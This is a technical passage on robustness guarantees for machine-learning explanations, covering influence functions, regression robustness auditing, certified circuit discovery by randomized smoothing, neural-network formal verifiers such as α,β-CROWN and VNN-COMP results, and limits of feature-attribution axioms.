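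For standard normal data, the derivative underestimates the median's maximum bias $b(\epsilon)$, and the error grows with the fraction $\epsilon$ of bad data. The bias is largest when all the bad data lie far out on one side, and $b(\epsilon)$ then solves $(1-\epsilon)\Phi(b)=1/2$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10% bad data, the maximum bias is 0.140 and the estimate from the derivative is 0.125. With 40%, the maximum bias is 0.97 and the estimate is 0.50. With 50%, the maximum bias is infinite and the estimate is 0.63.

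### The influence of one training example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used the same derivative to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. Suppose the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Removing an example $z$ moves the minimum, and to first order

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

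Here $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how sharply that loss curves in each parameter direction. Multiplying the formula's result by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the predicted effect on that input's loss, without retraining.

The mean is the simplest fitted model, the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $(z-\theta)^2/2$. Here $H=1$, and the formula predicts that removing $z$ changes the mean by $(\hat\theta-z)/n$. For the 5 in the original list, the predicted drop is 0.4 and the actual drop is 0.5. For the 1,000 in the corrupted list, the predicted drop is 159.6 and the actual drop is 199.5. Both predictions are a fifth below the actual drop, but in the second case the predicted new mean is 42.4, while the actual new mean is 2.5.

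The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang tried the method anyway on an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, adding a damping term to make the Hessian invertible. They retrained the network without each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

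They also showed how much a single training example can matter when someone alters it deliberately. They retrained only the top layer of a larger image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, then searched for invisible changes to those pictures that would flip the prediction on a given test image. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing one training picture was enough to flip the prediction. Changing ten was enough for all but one of the 591.

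Influence functions did less well in later tests on deeper networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with networks trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They ranked training examples by predicted influence and compared this with a ranking by the effect of actual retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also reduced it considerably. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to curvature, which increased with depth and makes a linear approximation less accurate.

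Some of the disagreement may come from the standard of comparison. On the ImageNet photo dataset, Basu and colleagues found that even the effects measured by retraining were noisy. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the earlier experiments and the metrics and procedures used to validate the method. The formula may also approximate something other than the effect of retraining, as the title of *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) suggests. Koh and Liang's appendix supports this for networks that have not converged, where the formula approximates the effect of changing the weight on $z$ and then taking one more optimisation step from the current weights. Full retraining could produce different weights.

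For deep networks, influence functions are useful for choosing which training examples to check by retraining. They don't give a worst-case bound, because the formula doesn't limit the error of the linear approximation when the loss isn't convex.

### A few observations that overturn a regression

Ordinary linear regression is convex and has an exact solution, so it is a good place to look for real bounds. The conclusions of many economics papers depend on the sign of one regression coefficient, such as the effect of a policy on income. One quantity to bound is the smallest number of observations someone would have to drop to reverse that sign.

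Trying every subset is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to drop just 4 observations from 400, and testing them at one second each would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence functions instead. They compute each observation's influence on the coefficient, drop the few observations that most strongly support the original result, and rerun the regression. If the coefficient changes sign, this proves that the result depends on those few observations.

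One example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,561 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.5 with a standard error of 5.9, which was not statistically significant. Dropping a single household changed the estimate to +0.4. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changed it to +7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, a statistically significant positive effect.

Broderick and colleagues found the same weakness in results much clearer than noisy estimates near zero, whose signs flip easily. In a study of Oregon's Medicaid lottery, insurance raised the chance that people reported better than poor health by 0.099, with a standard error of 0.018. Dropping 155 people, 0.66% of the sample, reversed the sign even though the estimate was more than five standard errors from zero.

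Standard errors don't measure this sensitivity to removing a few observations. They measure random variation, which shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of removing the most influential 1% does not. Suppose a million normally distributed observations, with no outliers or errors, have a mean 0.02 standard deviations above zero. The mean is 20 standard errors from zero, but removing the largest 1% of the observations lowers it by about 0.027 standard deviations and makes it negative.

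Sensitivity to dropping data differs from gross-error sensitivity. Regression has an unbounded influence function, so one sufficiently corrupted observation can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Dropping real observations is a milder change. Some regression results hold up well under it, while others do not, even after researchers have trimmed the extreme values.

The search can miss a fragile result. For example, a least-squares line through the origin, fitted to 50 points at $x=1$, $y=-1$ and two at $x=10$, $y=10$, has a slope of 0.6. Each of the two distant points has an influence of 0.16, so the linear approximation predicts that dropping both will lower the slope to 0.28. The true slope without them is −1. The slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2$, and the approximation keeps the denominator at 250, although removing both points reduces it to 50. Refitting without the two points would reveal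 the problem here, but someone who relied on the predicted change would conclude that no removal could reverse the slope's sign.

Some datasets contain groups of observations that matter jointly but not individually, and a search may never find these groups even if it recomputes the influences after each removal. A search therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of removals needed to overturn a conclusion. Freund and Hopkins (2023) stress in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that certifying a conclusion as robust requires a lower bound.

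Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, obtained both bounds for regressions with few variables. They allow fractions of observations to be removed, which can only make a conclusion easier to overturn, so a lower bound for fractional removal also holds for whole observations. When they regressed house values on every pair of features in the Boston Housing dataset, their upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other for most regressions. They certified that some conclusions would survive the removal of half the data, and showed that others were fragile even though the greedy search had classed them as stable.

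The exact algorithm takes time of order $n^{O(d^3)}$ for $n$ observations and $d$ variables. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the exponent for any exact algorithm must grow at least in proportion to $d$.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, get around this by accepting bounds that are always valid but not always tight. Their first algorithm separates the direct effect of removing observations from the effect on the covariance of the remaining data, and bounds each part. This works poorly when the regression includes categories such as countries. If someone removes every observation in a small category, the coefficient for that category no longer has a unique value, and the bound on the second part becomes very loose. A second algorithm, OHARE, analyses the categories separately. It gave the first useful certificates for real regressions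 with four or more variables:

| Regression | Observations | Removals needed, at least (proof) | Removals needed, at most (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, eligible households, third period | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon Medicaid, health better than fair | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |

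In the second row the two bounds are equal, so the minimum number of observations that must be removed to reverse the conclusion is exactly five. The first regression has 209 variables, most of which encode categories, and OHARE took 25 seconds on it. Reversing its conclusion requires removing at least 29 observations, and 110 are enough, so the true minimum could be anywhere from 29 to 110.

### Making a circuit stable by voting

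Circuits are similarly sensitive to data. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated circuit discovery as a statistical estimate and examined its variance. They used EAP-IG, which scores a language model's connections using gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. According to Anani and colleagues, the resulting circuits changed markedly when the task's prompts were paraphrased, and could differ substantially between runs on the same data.

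A circuit-finding algorithm has no simple formula that an auditor could analyse the way OHARE analyses a regression. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the algorithm with a more stable one. In its best-known use, protecting an image classifier, it adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly and cannot overturn a large enough majority. The argument treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. Researchers have also used randomized smoothing to certify attributions.

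Anani and colleagues' vote over random subsets is a form of smoothing, applied to the example dataset $D$ instead of an image. To draw a subset, they delete each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. A component's vote share is the fraction of runs in which the algorithm selects it. The component goes into the circuit if its share is above a threshold $\tau$ and stays out if its share is below $1-\tau$. Otherwise, the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the component.

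The guarantee has a short derivation. Suppose a second dataset $D'$ differs from $D$ by $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions. Draw the random deletions for both datasets together, so that the examples they share survive or disappear together. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the deletions remove every edited example. The remaining subsets are then identical, and so are the circuits that the algorithm finds. A component's vote share can therefore differ between $D$ and $D'$ by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If its share on $D$ is above $\tau$, its share on $D'$ is above

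$$\tau-\big(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big),$$

and this is at least one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\ge 1.5-\tau$. Solving for the largest whole number $r$ gives

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the ratio is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits. Like the median, the vote limits the influence of any single data point. One edit can move a vote share by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}$, or 0.1 here, whatever the new example contains.

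A higher threshold barely increases the radius. Even as $\tau$ approaches 1, a deletion rate of 0.9 gives a radius of at most six edits. Larger radii require more deletion, which leaves the algorithm less data in each run. With 50 images and a deletion rate of 0.99, most runs would have one image or none.

The exact vote shares are unknown, so Anani and colleagues estimate them from 1,000 random subsets. They use a separate set of runs to guess whether each component belongs in or out, then test that guess on the 1,000 subsets. A correction for testing thousands of components at once keeps the chance of any false certificate at 0.1%. For the image models, the algorithm limits the extra computation by scoring each image once and reusing the scores for every subset. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, certification took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary circuit.

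### Smaller circuits with higher scores

Certification made most circuits smaller, and it often raised their accuracy. The table gives accuracy first and then the fraction of components kept, with each method at the circuit size where it scored best:

| Model and data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83%, size 0.70 | 95%, size 0.34 |
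| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60%, size 0.40 | 94%, size 0.34 |
| GPT-2 small, gift-giving task | 100% | 100%, size 0.30 | 100%, size 0.13 |
| GPT-2 small, harder version with altered prompts | 79% | 85%, size 0.30 | 91%, size 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than task | 100% | 100%, size 0.04 | 100%, size 0.01 |

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image model, the gains were much smaller, and the two methods' best accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points.

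Abstention seems to account for much of the improvement. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsets did better than the ordinary circuit but clearly worse than the certified one. For the class "digital watch", the components the method abstained on responded mostly to things that appear near watches, such as hands and wrists.

The accuracy figures are easy to misread because Anani and colleagues test a crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet, they also test the circuit on the same images they derived it from. The results on shifted data are better evidence that the circuits generalise, but those tests also cover only one class at a time.

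The image results in the table are certified against a single edit. Anani and colleagues also tried larger radii, and with 1,000 images per class, ResNet circuits certified against 59 edits still beat the ordinary ones. For GPT-2, they report radii from 8 to 59. The largest of these deserve some caution, because the GPT-2 datasets have 100 prompts and radii of 42 and above use a deletion rate of 0.99, which leaves about 37% of the random subsets empty. A component can then get 95% of the votes only if the algorithm usually selects it when the subset is empty and no data can inform the choice. The implementation may treat empty subsets differently, but then the derivation would need adjusting.

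### What stays fixed when the data change

If the procedure certifies a component as in or out of the circuit, then with 99.9% confidence the majority vote on that component is the same for every dataset within $r$ edits of the original. The theorem states that the decision at the threshold $\tau$ also stays the same, but the proof establishes this only for the majority. In the example with a radius of five, a component with just over 95% of the votes on $D$ might have only 54% on $D'$. If the whole procedure were repeated on $D'$, it could abstain on this component, which would then disappear from the circuit.

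Stability does not measure how well the circuit matches the network, since an algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary set of neurons would get unanimous votes and the largest possible radius. An unstable component may still be important. If the network does use wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without the wrist detectors leaves out part of how the network works.

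On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right on 94% of the images and the full network on 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. The circuits are therefore better classifiers for their own classes, but worse explanations of the network on those images. A researcher who used them to find out why the network fails on ImageNet-A would be studying circuits that classify most of the images correctly.

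## How formal verification bounds the effect of a removed part

Unlike a stability certificate, formal verification gives an upper bound on the mismatch between a circuit and its network. The bound holds for every input in a continuous region, including untested ones.

### The verification problem

A verification query consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output that counts as a failure. For an explanation, a failure is a mismatch above the tolerance $\delta$. A program called a verifier searches for a permitted input that causes a failure. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network. If it proves that none exists, the explanation's mismatch is at most $\delta$ for every permitted input. A query can also end without a result because the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose.

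A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Complete verifiers exist for networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so such a network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces, and a program could in principle examine them all. But verifying these networks is NP-complete, and the number of pieces can be enormous. Practical verifiers therefore start with a relaxation, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler set that contains it.

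### Bounding two units that nearly cancel

Suppose an explanation leaves out two units whose joint contribution to the output is

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.1),$$

and that the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so $g(x)=x-(x+0.1)=-0.1$ at every point. Removing both units changes the output by exactly 0.1.

Interval propagation is the least computationally demanding way to bound $g$. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, working from the input to the output. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, then multiplying by the weights $W$ and adding the biases $b$ gives midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. The ReLU is then applied to each limit separately. Here the first unit lies in $[0,1]$ and the second in $[0.1,1.1]$, so the difference lies between $0-1.1=-1.1$ and $1-0.1=0.9$. Reaching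 the lower limit would require $x$ to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Interval propagation allows this because it tracks the range of each neuron but not the fact that both units receive the same $x$.

A Lipschitz bound keeps even less information, only the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of these factors bounds the stretch of the whole network. In the example, each of the two weight matrices can stretch a change by $\sqrt2$ and a ReLU by at most 1, so the product is 2. At the midpoint, $x=0.5$, the contribution $g$ is −0.1. No point in the region is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so $g$ can differ from −0.1 by at most $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which again gives a range of −1.1 to 0.9. The true Lipschitz constant on this region is 0, because $g$ does not change there.

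Products of layers' Lipschitz constants tend to grow with depth, but they are convenient when the removed part is in the middle of a network. If removing it changes one layer's activations by at most $\eta$, and the later layers together have Lipschitz constant $L$, then the output changes by at most $L\eta$.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the input. Its best-known form, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the number $z$ entering the ReLU can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

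$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ cannot change sign, the neuron is stable, and a single line describes it exactly. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. At the end it has a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. On $[0,1]$ both units are stable, so the two lines are $x$ and $x+0.1$. The $x$ cancels, leaving the exact answer, −0.1.

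If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 instead, both units are unstable. The true contribution now lies between −0.1 and 0, but the gap between each pair of lines adds slack. The upper line of the first unit is $(x+1)/2$ and the lower line of the second is $\alpha(x+0.1)$, so

$$g(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2}-\alpha(x+0.1).$$

With $\alpha=1$ the right-hand side reaches 0.9. With $\alpha=0.5$ the terms in $x$ cancel, leaving 0.45 everywhere. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can tune the slopes.

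Branch and bound can remove the slack that tuning cannot. It divides the problem into cases with fewer unstable neurons and bounds each case separately. Here one division at $x=0$ is enough. For $x\ge0$ the contribution is exactly −0.1. For $x\le0$ the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs between 0 and 0.1, so the contribution lies between −0.1 and 0. Together, the two cases give the true range of −0.1 to 0.

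| Method | Bounds for $x$ in [0, 1] | Bounds for $x$ in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | exactly −0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |
| Lipschitz, from the midpoint | −1.1 to 0.9 | −2.1 to 1.9 |
| Interval propagation | −1.1 to 0.9 | −1.1 to 1.0 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slopes of 1 | exactly −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.9 |
| Linear relaxation, tuned slopes | exactly −0.1 | −0.55 to 0.45 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | exactly −0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |

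Only the last method proves that the effect of removing both units stays within a tolerance of 0.2 across the wider region. The others would return no result, although the claim is true by a comfortable margin.

### α,β-CROWN

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to bound the neurons inside the network as well as the output. The β handles a complication that does not arise in the example.

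In a deep network, the program usually splits on the sign of a hidden neuron, and the inputs for which that neuron is positive do not form a box. In the case where $z(x)\ge0$, $g(x)+\beta z(x)$ is at least as large as $g(x)$ for any $\beta\ge0$, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on $g$ in that case. The program can therefore bound the sum over the original box and choose the $\beta$ that gives the smallest bound.

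Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons could require about a billion cases. Most queries need far fewer, because the program stops dividing a case as soon as its bound is good enough. The program also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values, and uses integer programming on small networks. An extension handles functions other than ReLU, including those in attention layers.

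### Two networks in one query

Hadad and colleagues bound the mismatch between a network and the circuit that explains it with what they call a siamese encoding. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, connect both to the same input, and hold the components missing from the copy at their ablation values. This forms one larger network with two sets of outputs, and the verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two sets differ by more than $\delta$. Bounding each output separately may not establish this, because two outputs that both lie between 0 and 10 could still differ by 10 on some input.

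Sharing the input is necessary but may not be sufficient. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested whether existing verifiers could prove that the outputs of two identical networks agree. DeepPoly, an incomplete method, could not prove this however long it ran, and ReluVal ran for hours without finishing. The verifiers approximate each unstable ReLU separately in each copy, so the slack in one copy does not cancel the slack in the other.

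Their alternative, differential verification, bounds the differences between corresponding neurons directly. Let $n_j$ be the value of a neuron in the original network and $n_j+\delta_j$ its value in the modified one, with outgoing weights $w_j$ and $w'_j$. The number entering a neuron in the next layer then changes by

$$\sum_j w'_j\,\delta_j+\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,n_j .$$

The first sum carries forward existing differences, and the second adds those that the changed weights create. Since a ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, it can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. For identical networks, both sums are zero in every layer, and ReluDiff finishes the proof in under a second.

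Removing a neuron means setting its outgoing weights to zero, which adds a term $-w_jn_j$ at one place in the network. If the neuron's value is small throughout the region, the difference starts small and the verifier only has to track it to the output. ReluDiff also keeps neuron values as formulas in terms of the input for as long as it can, which prevents the loss of precision in the two-unit example.

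Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the gain by comparing a tiny network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting one network's output range from the other's bounds the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Running an older verifier on the combined network narrows this only slightly, to between −21.36 and 19.13. One pass of ReluDiff gives −0.53 to 6.81. If that range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region, using the gradients of both networks to estimate where a split will help most.

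ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, while none of the tools it was compared with proved more than 413. Those tools predate α,β-CROWN, so the size of ReluDiff's advantage today is unclear. ReluDiff also requires the two networks to have the same layout, so it suits pruning and rounding but can't handle an explanation that replaces a layer with something of a different shape, such as a transcoder.

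Until this year, the competition's standard file format could not express a query about several networks, so people had to rewrite the comparison as a query about one. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows multiple networks in one query, and that most tools could already read most of the benchmarks written in it.

### Merging neurons without losing the guarantee

Another way to simplify a network is to merge neurons and choose the new weights so that the output can only stay the same or increase. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) develops this idea, and *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) explains the construction. Two neurons can be merged if they affect the output in the same direction. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. Each of its incoming weights is the larger or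 the smaller of the two originals, whichever pushes the output up. If $N$ is the original network and $N'$ the merged one, then $N'(x)\ge N(x)$ for every input, so a proof that $N'$ stays below some limit also holds for $N$.

If one neuron has incoming weights 1 and −2, another has 4 and −1, and both push the output up, the merged neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1. If both original neurons have an outgoing weight of 1 and both inputs equal 1, the original pair contributes $0+3=3$ and the merged neuron contributes $2\times3=6$. The 2019 framework first merges the pair whose largest gap between corresponding incoming weights is smallest. For the pair above, the largest gap is 3. If the verifier finds a failure in $N'$ that does not occur in $N$, it splits a merged neuron and repeats the query on the larger network.

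The guarantee is one-sided. It allows someone to verify $N$ by studying a smaller network, $N'$, but $N'$ may lie far above $N$ and so could be a poor explanation of it. Showing that the two are close requires an upper bound on $N'-N$.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) deletes a neuron if another neuron has nearly the same value on every input in a dataset, and adds the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to those of the other. If the two values differ by at most $\eta$ and the deleted neuron had weight $w$ into a later neuron, the total input to that later neuron changes by at most $|w|\eta$. Comparing the two neurons on a dataset gives an $\eta$ that holds only for that dataset. A guarantee over a region of inputs requires a bound on their difference at every point in the region, which interval or linear bounds can provide.

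*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that merges neurons with similar ranges over the given input set. It replaces them with an abstract neuron whose range covers every value they could have. A proof for the smaller network must therefore hold for all of those values, including combinations that no real input produces. In the terms used for explanations, this is a pessimal ablation of the merged neurons. The proof also holds for the original network because it covers the neurons' real values.

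### Pruning with a certified error

One can also use a verifier to choose which components to remove. Hadad and colleagues start from the whole network and consider its components one at a time. For each one, they use the verifier to check whether the circuit without it would stay within the tolerance over the whole region. They remove the component if the verifier proves that it would, and keep it otherwise. A loose bound can therefore leave the final circuit larger than necessary but cannot make it exceed the tolerance.

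They compared the certified procedure with the same procedure run on sampled inputs. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, sampling took 0.31 seconds on average and left about 13 neurons, but only 19.2% of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance across the region. The certified procedure took about ten minutes, roughly 2,000 times as long, and left about 16 neurons, but all of its circuits stayed within the tolerance. It makes a query for every component, and each query contains both the network and a copy of the circuit, so the time would rise steeply for larger models.

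### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition gives the clearest picture of current limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

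| Benchmark | Parameters | Permitted inputs | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ranges of 5 flight variables | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional network | 3.6 million | a small box around each image | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
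| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Verification tools have become much faster since researchers first posed queries about the collision-avoidance networks. Those queries took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs now take less than three seconds, though proofs on TinyImageNet often take 20 to 40 seconds.

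A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the biggest of the vision transformers, yet the 77 queries left unresolved were about the transformers. Some VGG16 queries change only one pixel value, so the region of inputs is tiny. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one easier to verify. The transformers are still hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all vary with the input, and each product needs its own relaxation.

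The success rates also depend on which queries each benchmark includes. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, discarded images that simple linear bounds could verify and images for which a long search found a counterexample, so the 123 proofs are all for hard cases. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound results, because it contains almost no known failures that could contradict a false proof. ACT produced 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks.

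A change of 1/255 is a single step of brightness in a standard digital image, too small to see. Larger regions are harder to verify and usually require networks trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition, with permitted changes of 1/255 to 8/255, and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 queries, which alone took about 35 days of computing. One network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labeled 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%.

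Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a standard counterexample search and then CROWN with tuned slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Splitting probably accounts for much of the gap in proofs, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and got results on fewer benchmarks. SuperSimple's success at finding counterexamples is another reason to search for one before attempting a proof.

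How a network is written also affects what a verifier can prove about it. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of the benchmark's queries, 96 of them with proofs, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of those 96.

Language models are much larger than the verified transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and checks whether the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the input. At a radius of 0.002, 40% of 50 samples passed. This result is a tested estimate rather than a proof, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2.0, and the evidence that this factor is large enough comes from random sampling and adversarial search. With a factor of 1.5, 54% passed,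 and raising it to 2.0 eliminated the false certificates that these checks had found. Detecting no failures in 50 samples limits the failure rate to about 6% at 95% confidence, and only if the factor was chosen without looking at those samples.

A strict proof still depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while networks run with rounding errors, so a proof can fail to hold for the running network when a case is very close to the boundary. Bugs are a bigger concern. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 incorrect or incomplete results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with none, but a clean record only shows that no errors were found on a sample of queries. Several groups therefore want verifiers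 to output proofs that a separate program can check, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

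## Guarantees for feature attributions

The residual of a feature attribution is the low-scored part of the input, so a guarantee has to limit how much the output can change when that part changes. The axioms that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy don't provide this limit, but a verifier can provide it for small networks.

### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image. It moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient on the way:

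$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. In the simplest version, it switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and scores each feature by the average change it causes in the model's output over all possible orders.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) singles out two axioms that both methods satisfy, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, or to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output if the baseline is a distribution. The paper's version of linearity requires that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*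 (2025) also discusses a sensitivity axiom, under which a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. A feature that has a large effect can also get a score of zero.

Let $f=x_1x_2-x_1x_3$, with input $(1,1,1)$ and a baseline of zero. On the straight path, all three features equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is therefore $x_2-x_3=0$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1=\alpha$, which averages $1/2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $-x_1=-\alpha$, which averages $-1/2$. This gives scores of $(0,\,1/2,\,-1/2)$. The Shapley values are the same because the two factors of each product share its value equally. The scores sum to $f(1,1,1)-f(0,0,0)=0$, as completeness requires.

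The score of $x_1$ is zero because its contributions to the two products cancel, but $x_1$ still controls how much the other features affect the output. Lowering $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 0 to −1, and then raising $x_1$ to 10 changes it to −10, although the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ total only $1/2$.

The problem is worse with a fourth feature. For $f=(x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3)$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, both methods give all four features a score of zero, and changing any one feature alone doesn't change the output. But setting both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 raises the output to 1, and setting both to −9 raises it to 100. Completeness constrains only the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, not the output at any other point.

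### What complete and linear scores cannot decide

People often use attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input $x$, for example whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a choice between two behaviours near $x$, such as the output rising or falling, and ask how well someone can choose from the feature's score alone.

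Their theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either behaviour near $x$ and consist of a couple of straight pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. Under these assumptions, no test based on a complete and linear method is better than guessing. For example, if a test recognises every rising model at least 70% of the time, it recognises some falling models at most 30% of the time.

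The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature $j$. By linearity, the feature gets the score it would get if it were the only one. By completeness, that score equals

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline. Changing $f_j$ at the baseline can therefore produce any score at all without altering the model near $x$. For instance, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $t$ and $\min(2t,\,2-t)$ both get a score of 1. The first rises at $t=1$ and the second falls.

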